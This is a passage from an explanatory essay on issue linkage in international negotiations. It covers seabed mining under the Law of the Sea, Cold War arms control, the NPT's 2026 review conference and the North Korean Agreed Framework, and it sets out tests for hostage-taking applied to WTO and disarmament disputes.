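|---|---|---|
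| The Enterprise | Members must fund one mine | Members owe it no funding, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must supply it on request if the market does not | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors to help |
| Production | Limits on output | No limits on output, but restrictions on subsidies |

The agreement also gave industrial states more control over the Authority's 36-member Council. When the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision on substance normally needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one "chamber" can block it. One chamber consists of four large consumers or importers of the minerals, so any three of them can block a decision. The agreement offers one of those four seats to the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States.

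Miners also gained more secure access. If the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, it passes unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes against it.

Developing countries kept the common heritage principle, the reserved areas and the promise to share income. They also kept a fund for countries whose mining industries suffer from competition with seabed mining, but it can draw only on voluntary contributions and on contractors' payments that remain after the Authority covers its administrative costs. They probably accepted these losses because an Enterprise without industrial members' money or technology was unlikely to mine anything.

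The 1994 agreement revised the terms but kept the treaty as a single package. Any state that has joined the convention since then has also accepted the agreement, and no state can join the agreement alone. Germany joined the convention in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and the United Kingdom in 1997. By August 2026, the convention had 172 parties, according to United Nations treaty data.

President Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on ratification.

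### Did the United States get the benefits without paying?

In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would abide by most of the convention's provisions, including those on navigation, and claimed a 200-mile economic zone. According to the Heritage Foundation, no foreign government has challenged that zone. Many of the treaty's rules have become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The United Nations observes that states generally judge each other's conduct by the convention even when one of them is not a party.

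The United States kept part of its side of the bargain by accepting other countries' wider zones, but it avoided the seabed obligations that developing countries had received in return for their support. Suppose the navigation rights are worth 10 to the United States and the 1982 seabed rules are worth −3. If outsiders lost the rights, the United States would get 7 by joining and 0 by staying out. If outsiders instead keep nine-tenths of the rights' value through customary international law, it gets 9 by staying out, which is more than the 7 it would get by joining.

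Members could hardly have taken those rights away. A country beside a strait would have had to stop American warships while letting other ships through, and few would have risked that. In the Uruguay Round, by contrast, the United States and the European Community could close their markets to states that refused the package.

By the same arithmetic, the 1994 revision should have brought the United States in. If it reduced the burden of the seabed rules from 3 to 0.5, joining would be worth 9.5, slightly more than staying out. But ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a gain this small gives senators little reason to overcome a determined minority. Because it could free ride, the United States lost little by staying out, but its continued absence since 1994 has more to do with domestic politics.

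Because it has stayed out, the United States cannot take its seat on the Council or sponsor a company for a contract with the Authority. These are club goods, available only to members, but they were worth little while nobody could mine at a profit.

### Mining outside the treaty

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up reviews of seabed mining in international waters. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. The agency relies on a 1980 US law and maintains that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, provided miners show reasonable regard for other states' interests.

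The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The company expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Approval would not be final permission to mine, since NOAA is deciding whether to certify the application and an environmental review would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). NOAA had already certified a separate exploration application from the company, and conservation groups sued over it in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

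*US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, reports that companies have sought or obtained American rights to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a mineral-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Their claims cover about half as much area as the international community has designated for mining. Some of these claims overlap with sites that the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries. If American companies mined those sites, developing countries would lose one of the few substantial benefits they kept in 1994.

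Commercial mining has not begun anywhere, and the Authority has not yet received an application for it. Forty-six countries want to hold the industry back, citing environmental damage and the lack of international rules.

Members of the convention have more leverage over minerals than over navigation. The treaty forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside its rules. A mining company also needs buyers and processing plants, whereas a ship can use a strait without either, and The Metals Company is considering using existing plants overseas. Members could therefore make American permits less valuable by refusing to process or import the metals, but only if enough of the countries with suitable plants and markets took part.

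### The 2023 high-seas treaty

Governments also negotiated the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement) as a package. Its four main parts cover marine genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and capacity building with the transfer of marine technology. Marine genetic resources are genetic material from ocean life that may be useful in products such as medicines. Few developing countries can collect or study this material, so a share of the benefits gives them a reason to support conservation rules that industrial states also want.

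The benefit-sharing terms are milder than the 1982 seabed rules. Members must share samples and scientific data, including genetic sequences, through open databases and collections. Developed members also pay into a fund each year, initially an amount equal to half their contribution to the treaty's budget. Members will decide later whether users should pay when they sell products, for instance through royalties. Developing countries thus receive some money without waiting for a profitable drug, whereas the income promised in the 1982 convention depended on a seabed mining industry that still does not exist.

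Governments adopted the BBNJ Agreement in June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks, and it took effect on 17 January 2026. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* counts 83 parties and 145 signatories on that date, while *Governing the Unowned Ocean* gives 85 ratifications. The parties include China, Japan, Brazil and the European Union. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified.

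A state can join the new agreement without accepting the 1982 package. Türkiye, which has never joined the convention, ratified the agreement in January 2026 and declared that this did not change its position. Keeping the treaties separate makes it easier to recruit such states, but states that stay out of the agreement still benefit from members' efforts to protect the ocean. *Governing the Unowned Ocean* also warns that companies may avoid the rules by operating through those states.

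## When has linkage helped arms control, and when has it blocked it?

The Law of the Sea conference had to satisfy more than 150 states, while most Cold War arms control needed the consent of only the United States and the Soviet Union. But these two were enemies, and a promise broken by one could endanger the other. Arms control therefore shows how linkage works between enemies, which the statistical studies of alliances and farm trade don't cover.

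### Nixon's link to Soviet conduct

When Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union wanted talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The previous administration had tried to keep such talks separate from disputes elsewhere. Nixon rejected that approach in a letter to his defence secretary on 4 February (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He wrote that a crisis in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long. The timing of arms talks would therefore depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and he wanted to keep open the option of not holding talks at all.

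Kissinger explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said that political disputes had often raised the danger of war over the previous 20 years, while the balance of arms hardly ever had. He feared that arms control alone would become a "safety valve" that made political conflict safer to pursue.

Nixon was less clear about whether political progress was a condition. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 February that agreement on one issue need not wait for others, but that progress in one area was bound to influence the rest. Later that month he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that political talks were not a condition for arms talks, but in the same conversation he said he opposed an arms agreement without political progress because it would create a false sense of peace. An American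 diplomat who attended the Dobrynin meeting thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage meant. The vagueness let Nixon adjust his demands, but Soviet leaders could not know how much restraint he would require.

Nixon was also asking for something Moscow could not fully deliver. He told de Gaulle that the Soviet Union supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons, but acknowledged that China made Moscow's position delicate. If Moscow had cut off those weapons, North Vietnam could have turned to the Chinese.

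The arms talks opened in November 1969 without a settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow, and the Soviet leaders received him anyway. They evidently wanted the arms agreements too much to make them conditional on an end to the mining. But they kept arming North Vietnam, so there is little sign that Nixon's linkage restrained them.

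A narrower political link worked better. West Germany told Moscow that it would ratify a 1970 treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders only after a satisfactory settlement on Berlin. The message Dobrynin brought Nixon had shown that Soviet leaders cared a great deal about those borders, and they could ease access to West Berlin. The four powers that had occupied the city signed an agreement in September 1971, and West Germany's parliament approved the treaty the following May.

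At the 1972 Moscow summit, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised restraint and agreed not to seek "unilateral advantage" over each other. They did not say which acts would break the promise. When the Soviet Union backed one side in Angola's civil war and later sent arms and advisers to Ethiopia, many American officials thought it had broken the promise. Soviet officials could answer that the United States was pursuing its own advantage by excluding them from peace talks between Egypt and Israel.

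President Carter's advisers disagreed about whether to link arms control to Soviet conduct in Africa. In 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to delay talks on a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, until that conduct improved. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep the two issues separate. Carter signed the treaty in 1979 but asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Soviet troops stayed there until 1989. SALT II never took effect, although both sides largely respected its limits until 1986.

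### The narrower bargain of 1972

In Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

Limits on missiles and limits on missile defences affect each other. Suppose a country wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads would get through an enemy's defences, and each interceptor stops one warhead. It needs 300 warheads against 100 interceptors, and 1,200 against 1,000. A government would therefore hesitate to freeze its missiles while its rival remained free to build interceptors.

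The Soviet Union had proposed limiting missile defences first because it feared American technology. The United States insisted on linking those limits to limits on offensive weapons, since the Soviet Union was quickly adding land-based missiles while the United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967. Limiting the American defence programme was the best thing Nixon had to offer in return for a halt. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on defences and agree on some offensive limits at the same time.

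Each side was building something the other wanted stopped, and each could stop on its own. Both could also check compliance by using satellites to count missile silos and large radars, but satellites could not show whether the Soviet Union was exercising enough restraint in Africa.

Neither of the paired agreements limited how many warheads a missile could carry, so both countries fitted more warheads to the launchers they were allowed to keep, and their arsenals grew for years.

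American negotiators also tried to use the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, to obtain deeper cuts in offensive weapons. They declared that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could justify leaving the treaty. No such agreement was reached in that time, but the United States stayed, presumably because it still valued the treaty. It left in June 2002 to build defences against smaller states. The next day Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that its parliament had made conditional on the ABM Treaty. Yet the two presidents had signed a separate agreement to reduce warheads only weeks earlier, so by then the end of one limit did not rule out all others.

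### Congress adds a link of its own

Nixon and Kissinger hoped that trade would give Moscow another reason for restraint. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay part of its wartime debt, and the United States would charge Soviet goods the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods. But that summer the Soviet Union had introduced a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment denying lower tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

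Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment in December 1974. The following month the Soviet government refused to put the trade agreement into effect.

Congress demanded more after the two governments had already agreed on terms. Like Lowland's demand for the island in the rail talks, the new condition threatened the deal. Jackson probably made it harder for Soviet leaders to concede on emigration by publicising the assurances that Kissinger had obtained in private. Congress had also capped export credits at 300 million dollars over four years, which reduced the value of the deal, so the emigration clause may not fully explain the Soviet refusal.

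The threat of the amendment may have achieved more than the law did. Soviet officials stopped collecting the exit tax in 1973, and nearly 35,000 Jews emigrated that year, compared with about 400 in 1968. Kissinger credited quiet diplomacy, but his private requests may have carried more weight because Congress was threatening to act. Emigration fell to about 13,000 by 1975, although the decline had begun before the amendment became law. Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders again hoped for better trade terms and wanted the Senate to approve SALT II.

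The amendment also damaged Kissinger's policy, because he could not offer lower tariffs as a reward for Soviet restraint abroad once Congress had made them conditional on freer emigration.

### Reykjavik and the treaty that followed

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. The link between offence and defence had helped negotiators in 1972, but it now hindered them.

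In Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Reagan a deal to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space defences to the laboratory. The two men also discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted on the laboratory limit and Reagan rejected it, so they left without an agreement.

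Gorbachev had a strategic reason for the link, since deep cuts in missiles would make even a modest shield more dangerous. A shield that stopped 200 warheads would hardly matter against an attack with 5,000, but it could matter a great deal if an American first strike had left the Soviet Union with only 250. Reagan saw the shield as protection against missiles and as insurance against cheating. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe the United States would do so.

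On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would settle intermediate-range missiles separately. Several considerations pointed that way:

- SDI was aimed mainly at long-range missiles, so giving up shorter-range ones did little to expose the Soviet Union to it.
- American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Moscow badly wanted to remove them.
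- The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently freed from internal exile, argued that the Soviet Union could overcome a shield cheaply and didn't need the link.
- Congress was already restricting SDI's budget and tests.

The first consideration best explains why Gorbachev separated only these missiles from the package. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A dispute over West Germany's own Pershing missiles did not hold up the treaty, because Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them.

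Cuts in long-range weapons took longer. Until September 1989, the Soviet Union refused to sign a treaty on them without an agreement on missile defence. The two governments signed START in 1991, but Moscow still declared that it could leave the treaty if the United States left the ABM Treaty. This let the cuts begin while preserving some protection against a future American missile shield.

The Reykjavik package had some value. The two sides learned how far each would go on every part of it, and the limits on long-range weapons they discussed there later appeared in START. But they could not conclude the INF Treaty until Gorbachev split up the package.

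### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers could each build more missiles if the other broke a promise. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have much less equal ways to respond. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, because they had tested a weapon before 1967. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, joins three sets of commitments:

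- Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.
- All members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and must help each other to develop it.
- All members promise to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

In negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Washington and Moscow mainly wanted other states to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, states without the weapons demanded disarmament negotiations and access to peaceful nuclear technology, but the disarmament promise they won was much looser than the promise they gave. Inspectors can find undeclared uranium, but the disarmament article sets no deadline, so a government can negotiate for decades without missing one.

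Those states also have few ways to punish poor performance. Suppose a country gains 5 from its neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, and would gain another 2 if the nuclear powers disarmed. If the nuclear powers don't disarm, it misses out on the 2, but if it left the treaty in protest, it might lose the 5 as well.

The non-nuclear states had more leverage in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term ended and a majority of members could have extended it for only a limited period. Members instead made it permanent, as part of a package with stronger reviews and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That resolution became an obstacle to agreement in 2015, when the United States blocked a review conference's final text over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone.

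The peaceful nuclear cooperation that the treaty promises is also only partly reserved for its members, because they may export nuclear material to states outside the treaty if the material is subject to inspection. In 2008 the main exporting countries exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, from their usual demand for inspections of all its nuclear activities.

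The complaint about unequal performance has grown stronger. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligation. *A Broken Bargain?* (BASIC, 2026) argues that governments increasingly treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties and demand restraint only from states without nuclear weapons.

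The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can partly defend their record on disarmament, because the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. But most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, so it is weak evidence that they are still pursuing disarmament.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to adopt one. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on including it, but Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear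 facilities.

Each side could point to a commitment the other had broken. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons-grade levels and had not let inspectors into sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran replied that the attacks were illegal and that its accusers were failing to disarm.

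The nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but they worked together to weaken the disarmament section. An early draft stressed the urgency of disarmament and called for a successor to New START, while the final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks. The American delegation said that all five states shared the disarmament obligation and proposed talks among them. China refused, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to pass its responsibility to others.

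Near the end of the review conference, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. The paragraphs included a discussion of the nuclear powers' national reports, which many other members wanted. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) recounts that Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it and China objected to taking out "part of the package". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran also blocked the decision.

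The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. That accusation fits the refusal to adopt the procedural paragraphs separately better than it fits the dispute over the final document. No delegation had shown that the procedural paragraphs harmed it, whereas in the dispute over the final document Iran was resisting a sentence about itself.

In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. Shifting the focus would remove one frequent cause of deadlock, but not the complaint about disarmament. Chatham House thinks something else might have blocked the document if Iran had not, and notes that the superpowers still reached consensus in 1985, when their arsenals were near their Cold War peak.

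The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s, although alliances and domestic choices are part of the reason. It is less certain that the bargain still holds for Iran. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty. Iran's parliament has had a withdrawal bill since March, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among the country's leaders. Sanctions and air strikes have reduced what Iran gets from peaceful nuclear cooperation, so it has less to lose by leaving, though it might still lose whatever diplomatic protection membership gives it against another attack.

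### Reactors and fuel for a North Korean freeze

North Korea, also an NPT member, announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors suspected that it had hidden some plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. North Korea suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States, and the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

North Korea and the United States both wanted a link. North Korea had suggested exchanging its reactors for a type less suited to making bomb material, and the United States wanted to stop the existing programme. They agreed that an international consortium would build two new reactors, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the cost. North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Neither side trusted the other, so they divided the exchange into stages.

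| Stage | North Korea's part | The other side's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Freeze its reactors and plutonium plant under inspection | Supply oil and ease trade barriers | The freeze held until late 2002; oil was often late |
| New reactors partly built | Let inspectors settle how much plutonium it had made | Then deliver the key nuclear parts | Not reached |
| New reactors finished | Complete the dismantling of its old plants | Finish both reactors, with 2003 as the target | Not reached |

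Under this sequence, neither side had to give up its strongest bargaining position first. North Korea kept its old reactors and spent fuel, while its partners kept the nuclear parts. The sequence also meant that, for years, either side could go back on the deal.

Delays to the reactors made it more tempting for North Korea to keep its weapons programme. Suppose the programme is worth 3 to North Korea, the reactors would be worth 10 once they were running, and each year of waiting reduces their present value by a tenth. Reactors due in nine years are worth about 3.9 today, so the exchange is worthwhile. If they are delayed by five more years, they are worth only about 2.3, which is less than the programme. The consortium poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, when completion before 2008 looked unlikely.

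Progress on the political promises was also slow. In the framework, the two countries agreed to move towards normal relations but did not say how fast. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, and the main easing of sanctions came only in 2000.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The consortium suspended its oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

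Critics of the framework blame North Korea for cheating. The framework required North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. Pakistan's president later wrote that a Pakistani scientist had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, and in 2010 the North showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The suspicion of cheating was therefore well founded, even if American officials overstated how far the work had advanced by 2002.

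Defenders of the framework answer that the United States was late with the benefits and then gave up a freeze that was working. President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. John Bolton, a senior official in his State Department, later wrote that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the framework. Defenders argue that Washington could have kept the plutonium freeze while bargaining over enrichment.

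Both accounts explain part of the collapse. The secret purchases seem to have begun in the 1990s, so Bush's hostility cannot have caused them, but late delivery may have encouraged North Korea to prepare an alternative. Ending the oil deliveries made matters worse, because North Korea's enrichment work was at an early stage while its stored fuel already held enough plutonium for several bombs. The freeze had kept that plutonium out of use for eight years and stopped work on two larger reactors that could have produced far more.

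### What the links to weapons had in common

A state loses much less by punishing a breach if the breach has already destroyed the agreement's value. If the Soviet Union secretly builds enough missiles to make an arms treaty worthless, the United States loses nothing more by leaving. But if the Soviet Union keeps the treaty and intervenes in an African war, the United States would lose limits it wanted for its own safety by cancelling the treaty. That threat is as hard to believe as Lowland's threat to end the tariff cuts over fishing, and events before Afghanistan gave Soviet leaders reason to doubt it. A president can still carry it out to protect his reputation or because voters are angry.

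Whether a link helps or blocks arms control depends on more than its subject. The link to Berlin, a political dispute, worked because the two sides could define access in writing and Moscow could provide it. The NPT's disarmament pledge concerns weapons, but it is nearly as vague as the promise of restraint that Nixon and Brezhnev signed. Linking two closely connected weapons programmes can also block agreement, as it did at Reykjavik, when one side wants to limit research that the other regards as its future defence.

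Linkage also depends on whether leaders have enough domestic control to deliver what they offer. Soviet leaders could order a halt to missile construction, and Nixon could offer to limit interceptors that the Senate barely supported. But normal relations with North Korea needed years of cooperation from Congress and later presidents, who had not agreed to the deal.

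## When does linkage become hostage-taking, and what stops it?

A state accused of hostage-taking, which means blocking an acceptable item to extract a concession elsewhere, usually replies that it objects to the item itself. Three tests help to judge such disputes:

- **Merits:** would the blocking state accept the item if nothing else were at stake?
- **Delay:** does waiting hurt the other states more than it hurts the blocker?
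- **Failure:** would the blocker really let the item fail if it got nothing in return?

Suppose Upland and Lowland draft an agreement on flood warnings that is worth 6 a year to Upland and 1 a year to Lowland. Lowland refuses to sign until Upland gives up fishing rights worth 4 in total. Lowland would gain from the agreement even without the fishing rights, so its refusal is hostage-taking. If the agreement instead left Lowland worse off by 1 a year, its demand would be an ordinary request for compensation.

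Upland loses 0.5 for each month of delay, while Lowland loses less than 0.1. If Upland expects Lowland to hold out for more than eight months, it does better to give up the fishing rights at once. But Lowland would also lose by never signing, so Upland may decide to wait. Lowland's threat is easier to believe if its voters care more about fish than floods, or if it expects a reputation for stubbornness to help it in later talks.

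Only the merits test separates hostage-taking from ordinary bargaining. The other two tests help predict whether hostage-taking will work. The merits test is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what a government privately wants. The government's earlier votes and offers are better evidence of that than its speeches.

### India and the customs agreement

At a conference in Bali in December 2013, WTO members approved the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. *The 12th WTO Ministerial Conference (MC12)*, by the Government of Brazil, lists the agreement alongside four decisions and statements on agriculture, including one about food stockholding. India buys grain from its farmers at fixed prices and sells it cheaply to poor households. WTO rules limit this kind of support, and India feared exceeding its limit. In Bali, members promised not to bring legal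 complaints against existing stockholding programmes while they negotiated a permanent solution, which they hoped to reach by 2017.

Members had until 31 July 2014 to adopt the protocol that would add the customs agreement to the WTO's treaty. India's government, elected that May, refused to join the consensus. It argued that work on customs was on schedule while work on food had barely begun. In November India and the United States settled the dispute by agreeing that the protection from complaints would last until members found a permanent solution, however long that took. Members adopted this decision and the customs protocol together later that month.

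India had accepted the customs agreement in Bali and ratified it in 2016, so the merits test points to hostage-taking. Delay did India little harm, since the Bali promise protected its grain programme for the time being, while exporters elsewhere had to wait for faster customs clearance. It is less clear that India would have let the agreement fail. Some members had begun to discuss going ahead without India, and the settlement meant it never had to decide.

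India's defence is fairly strong because the customs and food decisions came from the same package. If the customs agreement had taken effect first, rich countries would have had less reason to return to the food issue. But the Bali timetable gave members until 2017 to settle that issue, so India was demanding progress sooner than they had promised. The concession it won was also modest, since the Bali text had left unclear whether the protection would outlast 2017.

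This was a mild case that delayed the customs agreement by about four months. The agreement took effect in 2017. EconoTimes' *WTO members seek year-end agreement on trade facilitation review* (2026) reports that members hope to complete their second review of it by the end of the year. They still have no permanent solution on food stockholding, so India was right to expect slow progress, although its open-ended protection may have made a solution less urgent.

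### Brazil and the ban on digital duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as streamed films and downloaded software. The ban was temporary, and members renewed it by consensus at their ministerial conferences. Without consensus it would lapse, so a single member could end it by opposing renewal.

It ended at the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had proposed a permanent ban but reduced its request to an extension until the end of 2030. Brazil first offered two years. According to The Straits Times' *WTO suffers fresh blow as reform push hits a wall*, it later proposed four years with a review halfway through, but this failed to win support. Turkey also opposed the longer extension. The conference closed on 30 March without a decision on the ban, WTO reform or agriculture.

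Anonymous diplomats told the news agency AFP that Brazil had blocked the text to protest the lack of progress in the farm talks, Africanews reports. Keith Rockwell, a trade analyst and former WTO director, also thought Brazil was using the ban to seek concessions on agriculture. Brazil is a major farm exporter, so this explanation is plausible.

Brazil gave different reasons, urging caution because of developments such as AI and 3D printing, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. For example, if a manufacturer sends a design file for the customer to print instead of shipping a machine part, a country that has renounced digital duties could lose the tariff income on the part.

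Brazil also complained about the conduct of the talks. Kanth (2026), in *WTO: Brazil flags reversal of Geneva texts at MC14, raises integrity concerns*, gives a second-hand account of Brazil's remarks at the WTO's General Council in May, based on unnamed participants. The article appeared through Third World Network, an advocacy group. Brazil reportedly said that the ministers running the talks had altered between 20 and 70 percent of the texts prepared in Geneva. The new reform texts left out industrial policy, flexibility for developing countries and emerging issues in farm trade. Brazil said it had therefore fallen back on the usual two-year extension. It also said that one delegation had refused to discuss anything else without an extension of more than four years.

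The merits test is inconclusive here. Brazil accepted the ban but objected to its length. Yet apart from the review, its final offer was only months shorter than the American one. In May it still opposed a four-year extension, although India, a long-standing critic of the ban, said it could accept one, and Turkey withdrew its objection. The small gap suggests that Brazil wanted something besides a shorter ban, most likely something in the farm talks. It may also have cared a great deal about the review.

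The other two tests explain why Brazil gained so little. Brazil let the ban lapse, so its threat was real. But the lapse imposed no duties, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that nearly all major American trading partners had already promised not to charge them. The United States lost some certainty but little trade. Rockwell said that Americans would once have "swallowed hard and taken a hit" because they felt responsible for the system, but no longer would.

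### The American side of the link

The United States was also linking issues in Yaoundé. *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon, 2026), the American ambassador's statements from May, describes the package. In return for the longer ban on duties, Washington would have extended a second moratorium, which barred intellectual property complaints against measures that broke no rule. It would also have accepted new language on technical assistance and the digital divide.

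Barloon said the United States considered the second moratorium harmful, so extending it was a real concession and withholding it was not hostage-taking. Reform is a harder case. Progress on it depended on settling the ban on duties, yet in March Greer's office described the reform plan as American-driven and said every member had endorsed it. If the United States wanted the plan and held it back to get the ban, it was doing what it accused Brazil of doing. In May, however, Barloon called the draft reform programme "flawed", so the United States may not have wanted it much.

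A diplomat told Reuters that Greer had made delegates uncomfortable by suggesting there would be consequences if he did not get a long extension. In July 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods. Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* traces the tariff to an investigation that Washington opened in July 2025, eight months before the conference, although the tariff looks like retaliation. Digital trade was one of the investigation's six subjects.

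The American offer expired at the end of the May meeting. The United States and 18 other members then started their own pact against digital duties on 8 May (The Nation Thailand, *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*). The General Council met again in October but made no decision on the wider ban (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Members have set up a new process for discussing reform, but Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE: WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) finds that they have not narrowed their differences.

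Brazil did not get movement on agriculture either. Trade β Blog's *UPDATES: WTO agriculture negotiations from 2021* (2025), a running record, notes that Yaoundé was the third ministerial conference in a row to end with nothing on the subject. By October 2026, the agriculture negotiators were being taught the history of their talks and then repeating their positions.

### The Conference on Disarmament

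The Conference on Disarmament is a body of 65 states that meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. It has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs. Those negotiations have taken place only for a few weeks, in 1998.

For several years the main obstacle was that China linked negotiations on fissile material to parallel negotiations on preventing an arms race in outer space. The United States was willing to negotiate on fissile material but not on space weapons, so neither negotiation began.

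China argued that American missile defences, possibly with parts in space, could force it to build more warheads to keep its deterrent, which would require more fissile material. If so, a production ban without limits in space might have left China worse off, and its position was closer to a request for compensation than to hostage-taking. But delay also suited China, which remained free to produce fissile material while the states that wanted a treaty waited.

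In 2003 China said it could accept discussions on space instead of negotiations, which helped members adopt a programme of work in 2009 that included negotiations on fissile material. Pakistan then prevented the conference from carrying it out, arguing that a ban on future production would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks. Because Pakistan objected to the item itself, this was not hostage-taking under the merits test. The conference must agree on its programme again each year, so Pakistan only had to hold out until the session ended.

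Loosening the link to space therefore did not end the deadlock. If a state thinks a treaty would damage its security, separating that treaty from other issues will not win its consent.

### Hungary and the money for Ukraine

At a summit in December 2023, the leaders of the European Union's 27 members considered giving Ukraine 50 billion euros over four years. All 27 had to approve the plan because it changed the EU budget, and only Hungary refused. The EU was then withholding money from Hungary over concerns about the rule of law. The European Commission had released about 10 billion euros of it the day before the summit, but roughly 20 billion stayed frozen.

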